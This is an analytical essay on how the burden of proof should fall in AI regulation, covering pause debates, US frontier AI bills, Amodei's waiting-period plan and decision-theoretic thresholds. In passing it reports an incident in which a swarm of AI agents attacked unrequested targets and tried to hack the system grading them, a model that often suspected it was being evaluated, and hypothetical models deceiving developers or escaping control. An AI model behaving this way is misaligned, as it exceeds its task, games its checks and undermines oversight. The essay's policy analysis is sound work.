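In *Live disagreements with people around me*, published on 10 November, Katja Grace (2026), known for her surveys of AI researchers, argued that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it. She thinks badly designed rules would often slow development by accident, which she considers the same small harm. She also thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about superintelligence if it would be so good. She compares people who fear such a long stop to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

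Twenty days later, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. According to wolajacy, AI progress depends on the falling price of computing power and on huge investment. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end that investment, which would be hard to restart. The present may therefore be the best chance people will ever have to develop superintelligence.

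Much of this disagreement is about how likely a pause is to become permanent, and the surgery model can show how much that matters. In the 50% example, launching now gives an average of 700 years of life, waiting 9.4 years gives about 910, and never launching gives 40. The wait is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 24%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is eight months and gains less than a year of life, so even a 0.1% chance that the wait becomes permanent would cancel the gain. On the impersonal view, the 38-year wait is worthwhile if that chance is below about 48%, even if a permanent halt is as bad as extinction.

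Grace's first claim therefore holds up well for anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations and expects a pause to end. It is much weaker for someone who counts only existing people and thinks the risk from AI is modest. Her second claim is plausible, since a technology with large rewards would keep attracting supporters. But Germany's nuclear moratorium shows that a short pause can become permanent.

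wolajacy's argument about investment supports a longer delay better than it supports a permanent one. If the computing power that a given sum buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, and investment fell to a sixteenth of its present level and stayed there, developers could afford today's amount again in ten years. A ban on chip research, such as the draft treaty includes, would make the recovery slower. In the 50% example, adding ten years to the best wait still leaves an average of about 820 years of life, compared with 700 for launching now, provided that safety research keeps improving during the slump.

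## Frontier AI laws and the 2026 plans to slow development

American legislators have not imposed a pause on AI development. Their frontier AI laws and bills since 2024 mostly require developers to produce evidence about their models, but leave officials to show that a particular model is too dangerous. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can go ahead. In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed going further, with a compulsory delay that would apply even if nobody had shown that a model was too dangerous.

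### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

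Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing permission. If the state's attorney general disagreed, he would have had to sue and persuade a court. An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, but legislators weakened this to "reasonable care". The amendment gave developers a duty they could fulfil, because a company that does not know how to make a model safe can still show that it was careful, even though it cannot honestly give an assurance.

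Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a small model could be as dangerous as an expensive one, and that the bill ignored whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. They do not have to persuade anyone that the risks are low, and the law does not let officials block a model. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that a company can comply by publishing documents that meet the formal requirements but contain nothing meaningful. His example is Elon Musk's company xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only in cursory, general terms. Bullock still thinks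 light regulation was right for a state law.

### The GAAIA and FRONTIER bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). It combined transparency rules like California's with licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. Bullock considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he could not tell what would happen if an auditor found the precautions inadequate. The government could penalise a company that refused to hire an auditor or withheld its records, but a company that cooperated might be free to ignore the auditor's advice.

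Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a new emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

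The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding, so the restriction would end if the evidence remained inconclusive. The draft treaty for a halt has the opposite default, since its limits stay in place until governments agree to change them.

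The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets a benchmark for auditors, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is close to comparing (1 − p)C with pL. If L is 99 times C, a model with a 2% chance of catastrophe fails, because its expected harm is about twice its expected benefit. But the auditor could not stop the model, and the Secretary could do so only by showing that the risk was material and already present or impending, which may be hard when the chance of catastrophe is only 2%.

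Developers would choose their own auditors, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects that auditors under a similar Illinois law will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act counters this by placing a burden of proof on the auditor. An auditor loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it can show that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

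The emergency power might still leave officials with less authority than they have now. The Commerce Department relied on export controls when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. Bullock calls that legal basis potentially questionable and criticises the lack of due process for the company. The FRONTIER Act would provide that process, but federal officials could then restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe only by using the Act.

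### Anthropic's October draft

Anthropic's own draft bill provoked more anger. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been confidentially showing it to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

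Independent evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, DC, could halt a model, which suggests that the government would have to persuade a court before a model came off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and justify the order afterwards.

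The word "imminent" matters more than the number of casualties. If tests showed that a model sometimes deceived its developers and might escape their control once it became more capable, the risk would be foreseeable, but officials could hardly prove that it was imminent. By the time they could, the company might have published the model's weights or thieves might have copied them.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic replied that the bill contained proposals it had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft after the backlash. Amodei's June essay had left unclear whether a developer or the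 government would lose if test results were inconclusive, but under the October draft the government would lose.

### Missed deadlines

A bill's deadlines can also determine who loses. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework would require a government centre to evaluate the most capable models before their release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) marks up the proposal and highlights two limits on this requirement. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

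Khan calls this "automatic permission" and notes that the rule would be weakest when the centre was busiest. If companies submitted ten models while the centre could evaluate only six, four could be released without a completed evaluation. A developer might also benefit from answering the centre's questions slowly. The sixty-day rule in American drug law before 1962 worked in a similar way, except that the FDA could reject a drug.

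Under the opposite default, an underfunded agency could hold up every model without finding anything wrong with any of them. As a compromise, Khan suggests a fixed-length extension when the agency misses a deadline. Khan also accepts that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. However, nothing else in the proposal could stop a catastrophic release. Developers would have to publish the centre's findings and could be liable for severe harm, but neither measure would undo a catastrophe.

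The table compares the six laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | What developers must provide | Who must persuade whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safety plan, risk assessment, yearly audit | Attorney general must persuade a court | Release goes ahead |
| SB 53 (2025) | Published framework, incident reports | Nobody has to show that a model is safe or dangerous | Release goes ahead |
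| GAAIA (June 2026 draft) | The same, plus access for auditors | Unclear | Release goes ahead |
| OpenAI's proposal (June 2026) | Model for government evaluation | Nobody, since the evaluator only advises | Release goes ahead, even if the evaluation is unfinished |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Framework, incident reports, access for auditors | Secretary of Commerce must justify an order at a hearing | Any order lapses |
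| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Access for evaluators | Government must show imminent risk, apparently to a judge | Release goes ahead |

### The case for waiting, and a reply

Newsom's veto was part of a wider dispute about how much evidence legislators need before they act. In an open letter urging him to reject SB 1047, the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot only repeats what anyone can read in a library, restricting it achieves little. Obernolte and Trahan accepted part of this argument, since the FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that is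 already public.

Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, made a more limited claim in 2024. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies and called for research into how much risk AI adds. Their position is reasonable because a bad rule can be hard to repeal.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence it demands. Much of the relevant information belongs to companies that have little reason to share it, so legislators who wait for evidence before requiring disclosure may wait a long time. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the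 documents could be used against them in court.

The available evidence may also be misleading. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 28%. Some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler biases in how it describes them are harder to detect.

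Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies ran to delay regulation. They also report that five of the seventeen researchers had industry affiliations that the original article did not disclose. These are good reasons to examine who is asking for delay, but they do not show that the request is wrong, because a lack of evidence could be a real problem for AI policy even if tobacco companies used the same argument as an excuse.

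In their strongest argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. They list fifteen goals, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully achieved only one as of February 2025, creating a government institute for AI.

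Planners and decentralists therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both sides could accept SB 53, which consists almost entirely of process rules. SB 1047 is harder to classify because it required safety plans and audits but also prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk. The argument about gathering evidence supports the plans and audits much better than it supports the prohibition.

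Process rules can also have hidden drawbacks. Companies may fear that the documents they produce will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That answer is convincing if the documents are informative, but xAI's framework suggests that they may not be.

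### Evidence that outsiders can check

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) makes the case for better evidence about AI risk. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, one of the independent organisations that companies invite to examine their models. She thinks the current talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. Companies do report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

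Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and to publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then try each other's safety methods on their own models. Scientists with no stake in a company's success could join the debate about standards. Readers could judge whether an evaluator did a good job, which would make it harder for companies to choose lenient evaluators.

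Confidentiality affects the burden of persuasion. When a report that a model is "low risk" is confidential, the public has to trust both the company and its evaluator. Publishing the experiments lets critics challenge the conclusion. Cotra acknowledges that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR described its methods for investigating an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but left out the prompts and code the investigators used. Publication also cannot help when nobody knows how to measure a risk, and Cotra regards loss of control as an open scientific problem.

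If that is right, a regulator relying on safety cases could require a developer to argue that its model is safe, but would have no accepted method for checking the argument. Most decisions would then go against the side that bore the burden of proof, however carefully legislators had written the standard.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He writes that models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2023, Nora Belrose made a similar argument against a pause. As late as June 2026, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly sought measures such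 as transparency laws because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A government that had these tools could decide later whether to slow down.

By September two developments had persuaded Amodei that companies should slow the improvement of their models. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei believed it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

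The other was the incident METR had investigated, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar motives might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of infected computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

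The incident is better evidence than planners had in 2023 because it shows actual agents ignoring the limits of their task, but it does not show how likely the larger disaster is. A decentralist could argue that the mistake appeared while it was still small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and that companies can now correct it. The two sides disagree about whether the next warning will also be small. Amodei's claim that progress has accelerated matters because a fast enough increase in capability would leave little time between a harmless incident and a disastrous one.

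He also now has an answer to his old question about what to do with the extra time. He now thinks stronger models can teach researchers a lot about what makes AI go wrong, and he believes another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that those countries seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed itself to admitting outside evaluators.

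### Five principles and a waiting period

In November, Amodei turned this plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
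- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
- The government would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Most of this would produce evidence. The government would apparently still have to show that a risk was unacceptable before it blocked a model, but that is easier than showing an imminent risk, which Anthropic's October draft required. The capability thresholds would shift more of the burden to developers, because a company whose model crossed one would presumably have to show that its precautions had kept up. In another change from the October draft, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

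The waiting period, by contrast, would begin without anyone having to prove anything. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 January and the wait was 90 days, its engineers would have to wait until April before using that model to make future models more capable. Meanwhile, evaluators could look for problems in the finished model. If they found nothing and the agency did not extend the wait, the work could resume.

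This avoids the impossible proof that earlier proposals required, and it is much less likely than an open-ended pause to become permanent. Its weak point is the definition of a "much stronger" model, because a company could release a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait. The agency could also turn a short delay into a long one by extending it, so legislators would need to specify what evidence justifies an extension.

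Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

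Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and his figures are medians from a model with very uncertain results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
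| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies from January 2027 to every small improvement in a model, an assumption Lifland considers generous. He estimates that the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Much of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic keeps doing research.

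### Objections to Amodei's plan

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks the plan is far too weak. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. Development would therefore stop by default during the talks, rather than continue within limits as it would under Amodei's plan.

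Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how long safety research will take. Amodei believes an extra year or two would help a great deal, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A two-year slowdown in the United States alone could therefore erase the lead. Amodei would tighten export controls to slow China, but if Lifland is right about the time required, the controls would have to work extremely well to replace an agreement.

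Lifland also doubts that regulators can apply the capability thresholds, because nobody can reliably tell whether a company's precautions are good enough. He prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, since inspectors could measure that without judging the precautions. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because he thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

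In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's broader strategy of staying at the frontier to set a good example. He believes Anthropic's example is inadequate, so competitors may copy its speed without becoming safe enough. He agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the regulations, and that liability alone would not prevent a catastrophe.

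Decentralists object to the power the plan would create. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. The economist Robin Hanson thinks rules for pausing AI are themselves risky.

The accusation of capture has some merit. Frontier companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than newcomers can, and a limit on everyone's speed would help the current leaders keep their positions. Anthropic's October draft also shows that a company can ask for regulation while limiting the government's power to stop its models. But small companies would be exempt from the November rules, and Anthropic is accepting some delays before any law requires them. In any case, a proposer's motives are poor evidence about whether the proposal would work.

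The risk of arbitrary decisions is harder to dismiss. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, so that officials cannot act secretly or on a whim. Lifland, who supports the power to block models, expects contested judgments to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A time limit on each order, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce the harm from a mistaken judgment. But if a real danger outlasted the order, officials would have to prove their case again.

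### The Accord's deadlines and a lawsuit

While Congress considers these bills, the main federal measure is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that missed a deadline could presumably keep training and releasing models.

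According to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. As plaintiffs, they bear the burden of proof, so development continues if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The plaintiffs cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The companies cannot easily dismiss these warnings as the views of uninformed outsiders, but the warnings mainly support the general claim that advanced AI is dangerous. The plaintiffs must also show that the companies' conduct breaks the law and that a court order to stop is a suitable remedy. Amodei also believes that careful developers can build AI safely, so his warnings support much less than the plaintiffs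 need to prove.

One advantage of a lawsuit over a public campaign is that a court can order companies to hand over internal documents. If the case gets that far, the plaintiffs may obtain evidence about risks that companies have not published. But judges can keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might never see the evidence.

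## How severity, irreversibility and evidence should move the burden

Courts place the burden of proof on plaintiffs, such as the nonprofits suing AI companies, but nobody designed that rule for risks of human extinction. The table compares the seven ways of placing the burden discussed so far, using one version of each.

| Case | Who bears the burden | What they must show | Standard of proof | If nobody proves anything |
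|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary principle (Wingspread wording) | Whoever proposes an activity | The activity is harmless | None stated | The activity stops |
| US drug approval since 1962 | Drug maker | One drug is safe and works for a stated use | "Substantial evidence" that it works | The drug stays off the market |
| Proactionary principle | Whoever wants a restriction | The harm is severe and probable enough to justify the restriction | "Significant" probability, undefined | Development continues |
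| Reversal test | Anyone who rejects change in both directions | The present level is worth keeping | A good reason | People may suspect bias, but no policy follows |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Whoever wants to build superintelligence | Developers can build it safely and control it | "Broad scientific consensus", plus public support | The prohibition continues |
| Bostrom's surgery model | Nobody | Nothing, since the model only compares expected years of life | Best estimate | The best estimate decides |
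| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Secretary of Commerce | One model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding, defended at a hearing | Development continues |

Drug makers have the clearest task, because they must prove something about one product with one use, and the FDA has judged such proof for decades. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence ask for proof about a whole kind of technology that does not exist yet. Most of these rules also fix the burden in advance, regardless of the harm or the evidence. It would make more sense for the burden to depend on how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how good the evidence is.

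### Severity and the standard of proof

Hospitals, like criminal courts, adjust their standards to how bad a mistake would be. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, so that they miss as few real ones as possible. He concludes that unequal burdens of proof are justified when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and that people who dismiss the danger from AI have far more to prove than people who raise it.

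The threshold C/(C + L) makes this more exact. If a developer bears the burden, the probability that its system is safe must be at least L/(C + L), which is 99% when L is 99 times C. The required standard in the 2023 pause letter was safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Kaivanto cites work that puts this standard above 99%, which would be about right for those stakes. But some of the judges in Underwood's survey accepted 90%, which would allow a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, ten times the 1% limit for those stakes.

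Price suggests a much stricter benchmark, the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, which is roughly one per 10 million flights. He regards this as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Using it as the threshold implies that L is about 10 million times C. Someone who counts all future generations and thinks delay does little harm could accept that ratio, but it is much too high for someone who counts only people alive today and expects a delay to result in millions of deaths.

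Price's rule is mainly about when to take a danger seriously, which is a smaller step than a ban. Suppose a ban would remove all of the danger. With L at 99 and C at 1, its threshold is 1%. An inspection programme that removed a tenth of the danger at a hundredth of the cost would have a threshold of about 0.1%. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe would justify the inspections but not the ban. People who cite the severity of the harm to support a ban have often shown only that inspections are worthwhile.

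### Evidence about the remedy

Druzin and colleagues also argue that human rights law obliges governments to protect life from AI, even without scientific certainty about the threat. Even if they are right, a duty to act does not show that a particular licence or treaty is worth having. Planners must also provide evidence that their plan would work.

As in the licensing example, the threshold for a plan that prevents only a share e of the harm (r in that example) is C/(C + eL). Rearranged, the formula shows how effective a plan must be at a given level of danger:

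e > (1 − p)C/(pL).

The table gives the results when L is 99 times C.

| Chance of catastrophe without the plan | Share of the harm the plan must prevent |
|---|---|
| 1% | All of it |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% |

Strong evidence of the danger can therefore make up for weak evidence that the remedy works, and vice versa. Someone who puts the danger at 50% can reasonably support a treaty that only partly works, while someone who puts it at 2% should insist on one that works fairly well.

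Planners do not have to prove that a plan will succeed, because e can also stand for the probability that it works. A treaty with a 10% chance of working perfectly and a 90% chance of achieving nothing has an e of 0.1. This makes their burden considerably lighter, but they still have to give some reason for the 10% estimate.

Plans can also backfire. Suppose a national pause removed 30% of the danger by slowing careful companies, but added back 25% by letting careless ones overtake them. The net e would be 5%, and the threshold would be about 17%. If the pause added more danger than it removed, no probability of catastrophe could justify it, and a larger L would make the pause worse.

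### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

If L has no limit, the threshold can fall as close to zero as anyone likes. Someone could claim that a new spreadsheet program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying a future worth a quadrillion times the program's benefits. Governments that followed the formula would then ban the program. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging.

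A theory that avoids the problem is surprisingly hard to find. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and reduce the probability by about 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

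Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any guaranteed good for a minute chance of a large enough prize. On a timid theory, it is sometimes better to refuse a slightly riskier gamble, however much larger its prize. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The threshold formula is reckless if L has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends an intermediate view, on which rational people may differ in how they treat extreme risks but may not go to either extreme.

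Legislators can make decisions about AI without solving this paradox. Price replies that the objection hardly applies to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Decentralists can also claim astronomical stakes. If delay has some chance of forfeiting the same vast future, C grows along with L, and the size of that future largely cancels out of the ratio, leaving a comparison of how likely each path is to lose it.

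A claim that something has a tiny chance of causing catastrophe also needs a plausible mechanism. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can rule this out, but since there is no plausible way for it to happen, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance. The same goes for the spreadsheet program. Superintelligence is different because researchers can explain, at least in outline, how it might escape control.

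Price's reply is weaker for small measures. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a reporting rule removes one millionth of that risk, the rule has a one in 10 million chance of saving humanity. That chance is tiny even though the chance of catastrophe is not. Planners should probably defend such rules by citing their ordinary benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks, instead of multiplying one in 10 million by the value of the whole future.

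### What a year's delay can be worth

Severity and irreversibility often go together, but they call for different precautions. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed a principle for each. If a harm could be catastrophic, governments should guard against the worst case. If a harm could be irreversible and governments know little about it, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later.

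The second principle comes from 1974 work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities can keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they keep the forest, they can still log it later, but nobody can restore it within any useful time once it is logged. Arrow and Fisher argued that the authorities should count this loss of choice against logging. The forest may therefore be worth keeping for now even if logging looks slightly better on present evidence.

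Fisher later listed three conditions for this kind of option value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

For AI, suppose that launching a new system is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not, that never launching is worth 0, and that the chance of disaster is 5%. Launching now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

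Suppose instead that the developer waits a year, at a cost of 1, for a test that shows for certain whether the system is safe. The developer launches only if the system passes, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. If the test misses half of real dangers, the developer still has a 2.5% chance of launching a dangerous system, which lowers the value of waiting by 2.5, to 6.

| Choice | Expected value |
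|---|---|
| Launch now | 4.5 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 8.5 |
| Wait for a test that misses half of real dangers | 6 |
| Wait for a test that also rejects a fifth of safe systems | 4.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing and launch anyway | 3.5 |

This launch would pass the basic threshold test. Wrongly forgoing it loses 10 and wrongly going ahead loses 100, so the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, and the probability of danger is 5%. A planner couldn't justify a permanent ban but might justify a year's delay. By those numbers, a short pause takes much less evidence to justify than a permanent ban.

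*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) discusses two measures of the gain from waiting. Environmental economists use quasi-option value, the value of what people learn during the delay. In this example it is 5, because waiting is worth 8.5 with perfect learning and 3.5 with none. Investment theorists use Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value, which is how much more waiting and learning is worth than launching now. Here that is 4.

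Both measures depend on learning. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains that delay achieves nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Speed matters too, since in the example a perfect answer is worth waiting for only if it arrives within five years. If each year brought a 10% chance of the answer, the average wait would be ten years, and committing to wait for it would be worse than launching now. Planners who rely on option value therefore need to explain what researchers would find out during a pause, and roughly when. Nora Belrose objects that researchers learn most from stronger models, and a pause that stopped them from learning would have no option value.

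The theory also has technical limits. The 1974 results covered all-or-nothing decisions and decisions whose benefits are proportional to their size. Larry Epstein and others later argued that irreversibility often fails to justify caution when people can choose how much to invest and the benefits aren't proportional to the investment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the effect holds widely and that the exceptions are rather special. The dispute bears on AI because governments can choose how large a training run to allow. An argument for delaying a single launch does not automatically show how tightly to limit computing power.

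### Irreversible losses on both sides

In one sense, everything is irreversible. Sunstein's example is a person who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean a large, lasting change for the worse. Economists often mean a sunk cost, which is money the spender can't get back.

Restraint can be irreversible in both senses. Sunstein writes that irreversibility "might well lie on all sides". He points out that cutting the use of fossil fuels may mean building more nuclear plants, which carry lasting dangers, and that companies cannot recover what they spend on cleaner equipment. He still concludes that the permanent losses from climate change are large enough to justify the permanent costs of preventing it. Fisher thought that we could not tell from theory alone whether uncertainty about the climate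 was a reason to cut emissions sooner or later. Irreversible losses can differ in size, so somebody has to estimate those on both sides.

An AI pause has permanent costs too, and they would be largest if it never ended. In the launch example, suppose that learning is perfect but there is a chance q that nobody ever lifts the pause, so the benefits never arrive. Waiting is better than launching now when

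(1 − q) × 9.5 − 1 > 4.5,

which means that q must be below about 42%. If the test misses half of real dangers, q must be below about 21%. And if a permanent pause meant tyranny, at a value of −50 rather than 0, the limit would be about 7% even with a perfect test.

These limits give planners a reason to design pauses that end. If a pause with an expiry date had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, waiting would be worth about 8. If an open-ended pause had a 50% chance, waiting would be worth 3.75, which is less than launching now. Planners who want an open-ended halt should therefore have to show how it would end, just as a developer should have to show that it could withdraw a model after release.

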